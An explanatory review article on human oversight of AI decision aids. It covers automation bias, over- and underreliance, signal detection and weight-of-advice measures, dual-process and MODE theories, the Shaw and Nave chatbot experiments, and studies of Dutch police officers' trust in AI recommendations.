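# Do people deliberate over AI recommendations or defer to them?

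## What counts as deliberating over an AI recommendation, and how is it measured?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a system gives a recommendation and a person makes the final decision. Police forces, employers and hospitals use such systems, and the usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that they will catch the system's mistakes. To do that, they have to examine the recommendation, which people do not always do.

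Suppose a recruiter can interview five of 200 applicants for a job, and she invites the five that software ranked highest. She may have read their files, compared them with a few lower-ranked applicants, and found no reason to depart from the ranking, or she may have just copied the five names into an email. The invitations would be the same either way, so they can't show whether she deliberated.

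Deliberation means weighing a recommendation against the evidence in the case, in a way that could lead to rejecting it, as a recruiter does when she reads and compares the files. If she just copies the names, she is deferring, because she adopts the recommendation on the grounds that the system gave it, without such weighing. A recruiter who opens the five files only to find phrases for a justification has not deliberated either, since nothing in them could have changed her mind. Nor can she deliberate in any useful sense if her employer forbids departures from the ranking. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to act on it. People who have the responsibility without that control provide only an illusion of human oversight.

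If the software picks better interviewees than the recruiter does, deferring to its list may be her best policy on average, but then she won't catch its mistakes.

### From cockpits to language models

Much of the early research concerned aviation. By the 1990s cockpit computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions, and psychologists wanted to know how this affected pilots' vigilance. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. They described automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that a person relies on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it.

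Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the recruiter invites a highly ranked applicant whose file shows that he lacks the required licence. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when she doesn't notice that the software has misread a strong applicant's employment dates and ranked him 140th.

Both errors occurred in a late-1990s experiment for NASA that Skitka reported in *Automation*. Eighty undergraduates worked through 100 events on a simplified flight display while steering with a joystick. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid could err and that the gauges never did. They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events,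 while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for the unaided group, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 or 82 per cent when the true figure was 94. Overestimating the aid therefore does not explain why they followed it against gauges they knew to be accurate.

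People also often reject correct AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews, and examined cases where people's own answers differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. For four of the datasets, the researchers had to infer these rates by comparing people who saw AI advice with people who did not. Skitka's busy students faced very different tasks from these participants, so the two results don't contradict each other, but together they rule out the general claim that people simply follow a computer's advice.

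Overreliance is accepting wrong recommendations, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. An override is any final decision that departs from the recommendation, wise or not. Some underreliance may come from algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Automation bias, which is using the machine as a substitute for evidence, is one cause of overreliance, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. A doctor who studies a scan closely and still accepts the AI's wrong diagnosis has overrelied on it without showing automation bias.

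Selective adherence, or following recommendations mainly when they match what one already believed, makes deliberation even harder to identify. It can look like good judgement because the person accepts some recommendations and rejects others.

Language models make this harder to measure. A ranking or a risk score is a single output, so an observer can record who followed it. A chatbot may give the recruiter a paragraph about each applicant with three accurate claims and one false one, and she may use half of it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that research on human advice typically measured reliance as acceptance of the advice. Appropriate reliance is more complex to measure because a person must use helpful outputs and reject unhelpful ones. Gaube and colleagues think new forms of oversight will be necessary for systems that act on their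 own over several steps.

### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

How often people accept AI recommendations is the easiest thing to record, but a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether they deliberated. Suppose an AI system gives recommendations in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Two reviewers could each accept 90, even if one weighed every recommendation and the other accepted most of them without checking.

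| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 78 (97.5%) | 72 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 1.7 | 0 |
| Criterion, c | about −1.1 | about −1.3 |

Reviewers A and B each overrode ten recommendations. Eight of the ten that A overrode were wrong, but only two of B's were, which is what one would expect if B had picked ten cases at random. If every case has only two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong recommendation produces the right decision, A finishes with 86 correct decisions and B with 74, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

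The last two rows of the table come from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to give a particular answer. Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice. The hit rate, H, is the share of right recommendations that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong ones. Sensitivity and criterion are then

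$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.975) is 1.96. For Reviewer A, d′ is 1.96 − 0.25, or about 1.7. For Reviewer B it is 1.28 − 1.28, which is 0.

In the model behind d′, each recommendation strikes the reviewer as more or less plausible, and right and wrong recommendations each produce a bell-shaped spread of impressions. In the simplest version, where the two curves are equally wide, sensitivity (d′) is the distance between their centres in standard deviations (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The criterion (c) is the level of plausibility at which the reviewer starts to accept. A negative c means a general readiness to accept,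 and a positive c means a general reluctance. In Berger and colleagues' model, leaning towards acceptance improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm them when the AI is less accurate.

In the ten datasets Berger and colleagues pooled, people accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which means that people discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice and were reluctant to change their answers. These values aren't comparable with the reviewers' values in the table, because Berger and colleagues count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, while the table includes all cases, even those a reviewer would have decided the same way alone.

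Sensitivity is also hard to estimate. It requires knowing which recommendations were right, and an employer rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Wrong recommendations may be scarce too. A system that is right 98 times in 100 makes only two wrong recommendations, and even with 20, each decision changes the false alarm rate by five percentage points.

The formulas also fail for a reviewer who accepts everything, because z(1) is infinite. One correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. But it gives a d′ of about 0.5 to someone who accepts all 100 recommendations in the example and so has distinguished nothing.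 This happens because the correction shifts the rate based on 20 cases more than the rate based on 80.

Even a well-estimated d′ measures the results of reviewers' decisions, not how much thought went into them. A reviewer can accept a correct recommendation without thinking about it. Reviewer B may have considered every file carefully but lacked the knowledge to tell good recommendations from bad.

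### Measures of change, effort and opinion

Researchers can get closer to a person's thinking by asking for an answer both before and after showing the AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 used a procedure of this kind. Eight reported a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. This is a better measure than plain agreement, since a person can agree with the AI without being influenced by it, but it doesn't account for whether the AI was right.

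Some studies therefore count two kinds of success separately: abandoning a wrong answer for the AI's right one, and keeping a right answer against wrong advice. Comparing such studies requires checking their definitions, which can differ even within one paper. Raees and Papangelis describe overreliance in their text as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only correct first answers that became incorrect because of the advice. Someone who would have made the same mistake alone is counted as overreliant under the definition in the text but not under the formula.

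Switching to the AI's answer doesn't show whether a person deliberated. She may have switched because the advice led her to re-examine the evidence or because she assumed that the computer knew better. Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because it makes people form a view before they see the AI's. A recruiter who opens a ranked list usually has no view yet.

When the judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far it moves. They call this the weight of advice:

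$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If a recruiter scores an applicant at 60, sees that the AI gives 80, and revises her score to 65, she has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the AI's score, so she gave its advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice, 0.5 if she moves halfway, and 1 if she adopts the AI's score. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) used this measure because a final estimate close to the model's doesn't show whether the person moved toward it or started nearby.

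*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. The overall average was 39%, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), which attributes this to people discounting other people's opinions.

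An average like that can hide what individuals do. An average weight of 0.4 might come from people who all move partway towards the advice, or from a group in which four in ten adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference abstract by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and classified each response as declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. Compromise was the most common choice overall, though in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. People fairly rarely adopted the advice outright.

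Analysts also have to decide how to handle awkward cases in the formula. If the recruiter starts at 79 and the AI says 80, moving a single point gives her a weight of 1. If she starts at 80, the formula divides by zero, and if she moves away from the advice, the weight is negative. In one of its analyses, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops cases where the advice and first estimate differ by less than five units and cuts the remaining ratios off at 0 and 1. Other analysts could reasonably choose differently. More importantly, the weight doesn't show whether the recruiter deliberated. One who always moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate out of habit gets the same 0.25 as one who moves that far after rereading the file.

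Time spent and information opened are more direct measures of deliberation, but both are better at ruling it out than establishing it. A recruiter who spends ten seconds on five applications has not read them. Ten minutes on the screen, however, could mean careful reading, a phone call, or drafting a justification for a choice already made, and an expert may need very little time on an easy case. A log showing that the recruiter never opened a file is good evidence that she did not weigh its contents, but a log showing that she opened it establishes only that she had the chance. Skitka pointed out that people may make commission errors, following bad advice, because they never look at the contrary evidence or because they see it and discount it. Logs can help distinguish these two causes.

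A researcher reading such logs also has to consider how much time and effort it takes to find out whether a recommendation is right. If checking a qualification takes three phone calls, a lack of checking may reflect that effort more than the recruiter's attitude. The list of measures that Raees and Papangelis compiled from their 22 studies includes neither time spent nor information opened, a surprising gap in research on whether people think before they accept a recommendation.

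Of those 22 studies, 20 did collect people's own ratings of things like confidence, trust and mental effort. Such ratings can show how a system feels to use, but they are poor evidence of what people do with it. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid reported trying just as hard as students without it, yet they missed far more of the six unannounced events. Raees and Papangelis take a similar view of trust ratings in AI research, noting that people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

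## What do psychological theories say about when people think for themselves?

The best-known theories of when people think things through are older than AI recommendations. Psychologists developed them to explain mistakes in reasoning, the influence of attitudes on behaviour, and persuasion. They still give fairly definite predictions about how a recruiter will use an AI's ranked list of candidates, but only with some extra assumptions.

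### Fast and slow thinking

The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, measures whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. One question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The answer is five cents, but many people first think of ten cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

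Dual-process theory explains the mistake by supposing that judgement draws on both fast, automatic processes and slow, effortful ones. Daniel Kahneman popularised the names System 1 and System 2 for these in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) gives catching a ball and adding 2 and 2 as examples of System 1, and choosing between several job offers as an example of System 2.

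*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) summarises Jonathan Evans's 2006 account of when slow thinking starts. In his account, people begin with a fast answer and reason about it only if they notice a conflict or feel uncertain. They then keep the answer or override it. If Evans is right, a recruiter who copies five names from an AI's ranking may never have decided to skip the candidates' files, because the names looked reasonable and nothing prompted her to open them. She would be more likely to catch a ridiculous recommendation than a wrong one that looks sensible. Cognitive forcing gives people a prompt by changing the task so that they have to think before they can accept a recommendation.

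Psychologists dispute whether there are two kinds of process. The usual descriptions treat fast thinking as also effortless, unconscious and prone to bias. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh object that these properties don't reliably occur together. For example, a skilled radiologist may correctly spot a fracture at a glance, while someone who reasons slowly may still be biased towards the conclusion she wants. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011) argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements follow common principles, so two systems would not be needed to explain them.

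Evans and Stanovich defended the theory in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) by reducing the number of features that define each kind of thinking. They hold that speed and bias often accompany the fast kind but don't define it. They define the slow kind by its use of working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind while working on it.

This dispute matters less for AI advice than one might expect, since both sides can agree that people vary in how thoroughly they examine a recommendation. Stanovich's later distinction between the capacity for slow thinking and the disposition to engage in it is more useful here. A recruiter may fail to examine a ranking because she can't or because she isn't inclined to, and the MODE model describes how ability and inclination combine.

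### The MODE model

Russell Fazio proposed the MODE model in 1990. The name stands for motivation and opportunity as determinants of the process by which attitudes affect behaviour. An attitude, in this model, is a link in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it. When the link is strong, meeting the thing brings the evaluation to mind whether or not the person wants it to. Fazio and Olson (2013), in *The MODE model*, describe what follows, and for a recruiter with ranking software it would go like this:

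1. She opens the ranked list, and her evaluation of the software comes to mind automatically.
2. That evaluation colours what she sees. If she likes the software, a thin CV in third place looks like hidden promise. If she dislikes it, the same CV looks like proof that the ranking is broken.
3. She acts on this impression, unless she has both the motivation and the opportunity to reason further.
4. If she has both, she weighs the evidence in the files and may correct her first impression.

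The model predicts that people act on their attitude toward the system by default, so they defer if they trust it and reject its recommendation if they don't. This is compatible with Berger and colleagues' finding that people often stick to their own wrong answers.

Fazio and Olson cite experiments on capital punishment as evidence for the second step. Participants judged research to be better conducted when it supported their views on the death penalty, and this bias was stronger in people whose views came to mind more easily. Selective adherence could arise in the same way if a recruiter finds the software's reasoning sound whenever she likes its conclusion.

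Motivation can come from people wanting to be accurate, having to answer for the decision, or worrying about how they will look to others. Opportunity means having the time and mental resources to reason. Fazio and Olson describe opportunity as a gate, because a person who is exhausted or has to respond at once can't act on even a strong wish to be careful.

Sanbonmatsu and Fazio (1990), in *The Role of Attitudes in Memory-Based Decision Making*, tested whether a careful choice needs both motivation and time to think. Participants read descriptions of two department stores, formed an overall impression of each, and then said where they would buy a camera. One store was better in general, but the other had the better camera department. Choosing the generally better store suggested that participants had relied on their overall impression, while choosing the other suggested that they had made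 the effort to recall the details. The researchers told some participants that they would have to explain their choice publicly, and put half of them under time pressure. Participants were more likely to choose the store with the better camera department only when they both expected to explain their choice and had time to think.

The result is clear, but it concerns one imaginary purchase. Fazio and Olson also admit that they have pursued evidence about opportunity "with less vigor" than evidence about motivation. They rely partly on other researchers' findings, for instance that time limits and alcohol make it harder for people to hold back an automatic reaction.

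Motivated people can also correct too much. In a 1995 study of racial attitudes that Fazio and Olson describe, some participants had negative automatic reactions to Black people but strongly wanted not to act on prejudice. Their questionnaire answers showed less prejudice than those of people whose automatic reactions were positive. A recruiter who is anxious to prove her independence might similarly reject good recommendations. Motivation should improve her decisions only if she wants to get the answer right rather than to look independent.

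### What changes when the attitude is towards an AI system

In *Implicit and Explicit Measures of Attitudes*, Olson and Fazio (2009) present the model as an explanation of when and how attitudes relate to behaviour. Applying it to AI advice involves at least four assumptions.

The most obvious is that the reviewer has an attitude towards the system strong enough to come to mind automatically. A recruiter on her first day with new software may have no such attitude, though she might have one towards computers in general. *The MODE Model and Its Implications for Studying the Media* (Ewoldsen, Rhodes and Fazio, 2014) extends the model to how people process media messages. This is closer to reading a system's advice, but a newspaper's message is not a recommendation about a case that the reader has to decide.

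*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a 2021 review, reports that general attitudes correlate well with patterns of behaviour but not with specific acts. A recruiter's general opinion of AI might therefore predict how many of 100 recommendations she accepts, but not whether she accepts any particular one.

The department-store participants had already read all the evidence they needed and only had to remember it. A recruiter has to find the evidence, so opportunity must also include verification cost, the time and effort that checking takes. An hour is plenty of time to check a licence number but far too little to find out how someone behaved in her last job.

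Finally, the recruiter has attitudes towards the applicants as well as the software. In another study that Fazio and Olson describe, people evaluated applications to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme, from Black and White candidates with matched credentials. Participants' automatic racial attitudes predicted how they rated the Black candidates relative to the White ones. If a recruiter instinctively trusts the software but dislikes an applicant it ranks highly, the two automatic attitudes conflict, and the MODE model doesn't predict which will have more influence.

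### Judging by surface cues

Petty and Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model (*Communication and Persuasion*, 1986) describes how messages change people's minds. People who are motivated and able to think about a message take the central route to persuasion and examine its arguments. People who lack the motivation or ability take the peripheral route and judge the message by surface cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert or how many arguments there are.

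The MODE model and Petty and Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model both hold that careful thought requires motivation and some form of ability, but they differ about what guides people otherwise. In the MODE model, people rely on an evaluation they already hold, while in the Elaboration Likelihood Model they can rely on something on the screen. That makes the second model more useful for understanding the recruiter on her first day, when she has no settled view of the software but can see that it reports "94% match" and gives three neat reasons for each name. It also suggests a different remedy, changing the wording or layout, which should affect an inattentive reader at once, whereas an attitude built up over months would take longer to shift.

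Petty and Cacioppo's model also suggests a test for deliberation, which is to vary the strength of the arguments and see whether people accept the strong ones more often.

### When one of the two is missing

The table applies the MODE model to four invented cases.

| | Little opportunity | Enough opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Little motivation** | Acts on her attitude to the system. A recruiter has 20 minutes for 200 applicants and nobody will review the shortlist, so she sends the top five names. | Still acts on her attitude. A police analyst has a quiet afternoon, but nobody checks his work, so he passes on a face-recognition match without comparing the photographs. |
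| **Strong motivation** | Wants to check but can't, so falls back on her attitude. A triage nurse will answer for any mistake, but 40 patients are waiting and she has a minute for each. | Weighs the recommendation against the evidence. A recruiter must defend her shortlist to a panel and has two days to read the files. |

In all but the last case, people will tend to accept the system's recommendation if they trust the system and reject it if they distrust the system. Giving the analyst more time or lecturing the nurse about responsibility should therefore make little difference.

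A multiplication shows how strong this prediction is, and where it stops. Suppose that a reviewer is motivated enough in a proportion *m* of her cases, has enough opportunity in a proportion *o*, and that these are independent. If she deliberates only when she has both, then

$$P(\text{deliberates}) = m \times o$$

Suppose the probability that a person deliberates is her motivation multiplied by her opportunity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If both are 0.2, she deliberates in 4% of cases. Raising only opportunity to 0.9 increases this to 18%, and raising both to 0.9 increases it to 81%. But if her motivation is already 0.7, raising only opportunity from 0.2 to 0.9 takes her from 14% to 63%. Increasing one condition has little effect only when the other is low, so an experiment in which extra time increases deliberation would refute the model only if participants had little motivation.

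Even people with the motivation and ability to think for themselves may not do so. Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues have proposed a rival account in which a desire leads to action only if it becomes a goal and that goal dominates the person's other goals at the time. A recruiter may want an accurate shortlist and have all day to produce one, but if her dominant goal is to clear her inbox, she will do that instead. In economic models of reviewer effort, checking also depends on what the reviewer could gain by spending the time on something else.

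### Three experiments with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School ran three experiments on how people use AI answers, and preregistered their hypotheses. Together with a small online replication, the experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers.

In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Shaw and Nave gave 121 of them no AI and the other 238 a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The model's age matters little because the researchers controlled which answers it gave.

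People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Participants without AI got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident, averaging 77.0 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.3 for participants without AI, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

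The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot caused mistakes. Its wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, so some participants would have typed "ten cents" without any help. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the questions it got wrong. If the chatbot made no difference when they left it closed, consulting it reduced their right answers by roughly 27 per 100 of these questions (14.3 ÷ 0.528). The other 50 or so wrong answers that they followed were probably mistakes they would have made alone. They may have deferred on those questions too, but doing so would not have lowered their accuracy.

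#### Time pressure

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot for all but one question each, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per question. On the question without AI, 32.6% of people with the time limit were right, compared with 46.9% of those without it, so the limit did make it harder to think. But it hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). An analysis pooling all the experiments did find that time pressure multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer, rather than correcting it, by 3.2. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 9.88, which is compatible with almost no effect or a very large one.

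Deferring to the chatbot under time pressure helped when the chatbot was right. Among people with the time limit, those who used it at least twice answered 71.3% of those questions correctly, while those who used it once or never answered 34.0% of all questions correctly. When the chatbot was wrong, the first group's accuracy fell to 12.1%.

The MODE model makes a more specific prediction: attitudes should matter more when people have no time to think. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow the chatbot, but this relationship was about equally strong with and without the time limit. This is weak evidence against applying the model to AI advice, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, without time pressure, and their answers may differ from the evaluation that came to mind under the time limit.

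#### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, 450 people took part online without a time limit. One group earned $0.20 for each right answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after each question whether their answer was right. The control group got neither payment nor feedback. The rates below are for questions on which people consulted the chatbot, and the last two rows are calculated from those rates using the signal detection formulas.

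| | Control | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | about 0.3 | about 1.2 |
| Criterion, c | about −1.0 | about −0.8 |

With payment and feedback, people overrode 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. They became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while their general readiness to accept answers changed little. If they had simply become suspicious, they would have overridden more of both. They also did better on the question they answered without AI, with 64.2% accuracy compared with 42.4% in the control group, so the control group evidently had ability it wasn't using.

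The paper is inconsistent about the two groups' sizes. Its methods section lists 238 people in the payment group and 212 in the control group, but a figure note and the published standard errors imply the reverse. This looks like a slip in the write-up, and it doesn't affect the percentages.

This result fits the MODE model well. Everyone had unlimited time, so motivation was the missing condition, and supplying it helped. But we can't attribute the whole improvement to money, because the same people also received feedback. Being told "incorrect" after following the chatbot teaches people that it makes mistakes, which could lower their trust in it without making them care more about accuracy. Even in this group, people who consulted the chatbot followed more than half of its wrong answers.

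None of the three experiments tests the prediction that one condition alone has little effect, because none combined a time limit with payment. A fourth experiment could test it by giving paid and unpaid participants the same questions, with and without a deadline. If the model is right, payment should help much less under the deadline.

#### Who followed the wrong answers

Across the experiments, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong AI answer rather than correcting it. For participants one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, the odds were 0.46 times as high. For those one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, which Shaw and Nave measured with a two-minute reasoning test, the odds were 0.37 times as high.

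Need for cognition resembles motivation, and fluid intelligence resembles the mental resources that Fazio and Olson count as opportunity, so both results are in the direction the MODE model suggests. The result for need for cognition is less certain, because in the first experiment alone it did not reliably predict whether people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also report the effect of each trait separately, which can't show the model's main claim that intelligence helps little without the inclination to think.

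### Is AI a third system?

Shaw and Nave go further by proposing a System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside a person's head. They think dual-process theory has a gap because it assumes that all thinking happens inside the head. A person can use System 3 for cognitive offloading, handing over part of a task while still reasoning about it. Or she can slip into cognitive surrender, adopting the AI's answer without checking it and treating it as her own. Cognitive surrender is close to deference. Shaw and Nave consider it broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors, and they accept that it can be sensible when the AI is the better judge.

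They measure surrender more crudely than they define it. They count following a wrong chatbot answer as surrender and overriding it with the right one as offloading, which makes 73.2% of the relevant answers surrender and 19.7% offloading. But the final answer doesn't show how a person reached it, so someone who ignored the chatbot's answer and worked out the right one entirely by herself counts as having offloaded.

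The experiments give little reason to add a third system, because the older theories already predict most of the results. People who were more trusting followed wrong advice more often, and people with a reason to be accurate followed it less. System 3 might be useful for explaining when people open the chatbot at all, which the MODE model doesn't address. For that, Shaw and Nave would need to predict how consulting AI differs from consulting any other source.

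In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection. A patient who accepts a confident doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning also adopts someone else's answer, but nobody calls the doctor a new system in the patient's mind. They expect that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would have produced the same results. As far as their paper indicates, nobody has tested this on Shaw and Nave's questions, and they cite work by Glickman and Sharot (2025) that points the other way, in which AI systems amplified people's biases more than other people did. They also argue that the idea of surrender is inconsistent, because people surrender to something outside themselves, while System 3 was supposed to be part of their own cognition. This last objection seems to be mostly about the word "system".

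Their own proposal, called System 0, is that AI increasingly selects and orders the information a person sees before her fast or slow thinking begins. Shaw and Nave's participants saw the whole question and chose whether to ask for help. A recruiter with a ranked list, by contrast, can read the top five files carefully and never learn that the best applicant was 140th. Her motivation and opportunity to examine the recommendation are of limited use if she only examines the files the software ranked highest.

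Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues go further and claim that such systems can become part of a person's mind while serving aims that someone else chose, which they call cognitive colonization. They acknowledge that the concept is theoretical and that no experiment has yet isolated it. In support, they cite Vicente and Matute's 2023 finding that people who did a simulated medical diagnosis task with a biased AI kept making its errors after losing access to it. Glickman and Sharot's 2025 results also suggest that working with a biased system can change people's own judgements. But ordinary learning could explain why the errors persisted, without the AI becoming part of anyone's mind. Students who learn a wrong rule from a textbook also keep applying it after they close the book.

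## Do police officers question what the AI tells them?

Shaw and Nave's participants had no special knowledge to check the chatbot's answers against, but police officers often know from years of work how burglars behave and which roads robbers take. This knowledge should help them notice a recommendation that makes no sense, though it may also lead them to reject a good one because it is unfamiliar.

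### Advice that contradicts experience

For *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen surveyed 124 Dutch police officers online. Each officer read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) in which they had to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, similar to one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to wait. The officers then chose a place and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

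Officers whom Selten and colleagues interviewed beforehand said that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by motorway. In that scenario, advice to wait near the motorway matched professional judgement, while advice to wait at the other location conflicted with it. The researchers randomly chose which advice each officer saw and whether it came with a short explanation, such as that robbery suspects often flee by motorway.

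| Average trust (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent advice | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Incongruent advice | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Over 294 completed scenarios, officers trusted advice that contradicted their own judgment 0.377 points less than advice that matched it (p = .003). Explanations had no significant effect (p = .328). Even contradictory advice got an average trust rating above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that officers only trust advice that confirms what they already thought.

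The experiment also provides more evidence about trust than about what officers did. Selten and colleagues tested whether officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but none of their three hypotheses was that officers would follow congruent advice more often. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by about 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.62). At that rate, a 0.377-point difference in trust would raise the odds by only about 10%, though congruence may also have affected officers' choices in ways not reflected in their trust ratings.

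Selten and colleagues' analysis excluded a group of officers who had received no recommendation, so it has no baseline for what officers would have chosen without the AI. One of the congruent groups also scored higher on general trust in technology than one of the incongruent groups, by less than 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers considered this difference too small to matter, but the effect they were studying was smaller than 0.4 points.

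### Rejecting advice can be reasonable

Lower trust in incongruent advice is what careful weighing would produce. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers took the motorway, and the system picks the right one of two roads 75% of the time. If its mistakes have nothing to do with hers, she can multiply her odds by the odds that the system is right:

$$\text{System says motorway:}\quad \frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 12, \text{ or } 92\%$$

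$$\text{System says the other road:}\quad \frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 1.33, \text{ or } 57\%$$

She should wait by the motorway either way. She should also think the system has a 92% chance of being right when its advice matches her judgment and a 43% chance when it doesn't. Selten and colleagues' trust scale included an item on whether the AI had given a correct recommendation, so a perfectly rational officer would have given a lower score to advice that didn't match her judgment.

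An officer who dismisses anything unfamiliar would make the same choices. Researchers could distinguish the two by varying the system's reliability. If it were right 95% of the time and recommended the other road, the first officer's confidence in the motorway should fall to about 17%, and she should switch, while the second officer would still choose the motorway.

The experiment's scenarios also had no true escape route, so no recommendation was objectively wrong and officers had no mistakes to catch. The system was new to them, too. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias mainly occurs where people have long used highly reliable systems, so these officers might have become less critical after a year of good predictions.

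Selective adherence is more worrying when the belief behind it is a prejudice. According to Selten and colleagues' summary, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) found that AI recommendations did not override decision-makers' stereotypes, and that people were more likely to trust recommendations that fitted those stereotypes. An officer who wrongly associates a neighbourhood with crime may therefore accept a biased prediction about it and reject a fairer one.

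### Retired officers and wrong predictions

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) did include wrong advice in *"Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system"*. They asked 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 people without police experience to decide which crime hotspot to patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read an officer's diary notes, made a choice, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final choice, with three minutes to decide. The AI gave a written explanation, a visual one, both or neither.

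No type of explanation helped people follow right recommendations and reject wrong ones. Retired officers who saw both text and visuals reported more trust in the AI (61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the others), but they didn't make better decisions. The 12 officers were spread over four conditions, so one or two with unusually high trust could have produced the difference.

The retired officers chose the right hotspot in about four of the eight rounds, and the other participants in about three. The AI was right in four rounds and the diary notes in five, so the officers did no better than if they had always followed the AI, and worse than if they had always followed the notes. However, the researchers had simply assigned a right answer to each round, so a participant could reason sensibly and still be wrong.

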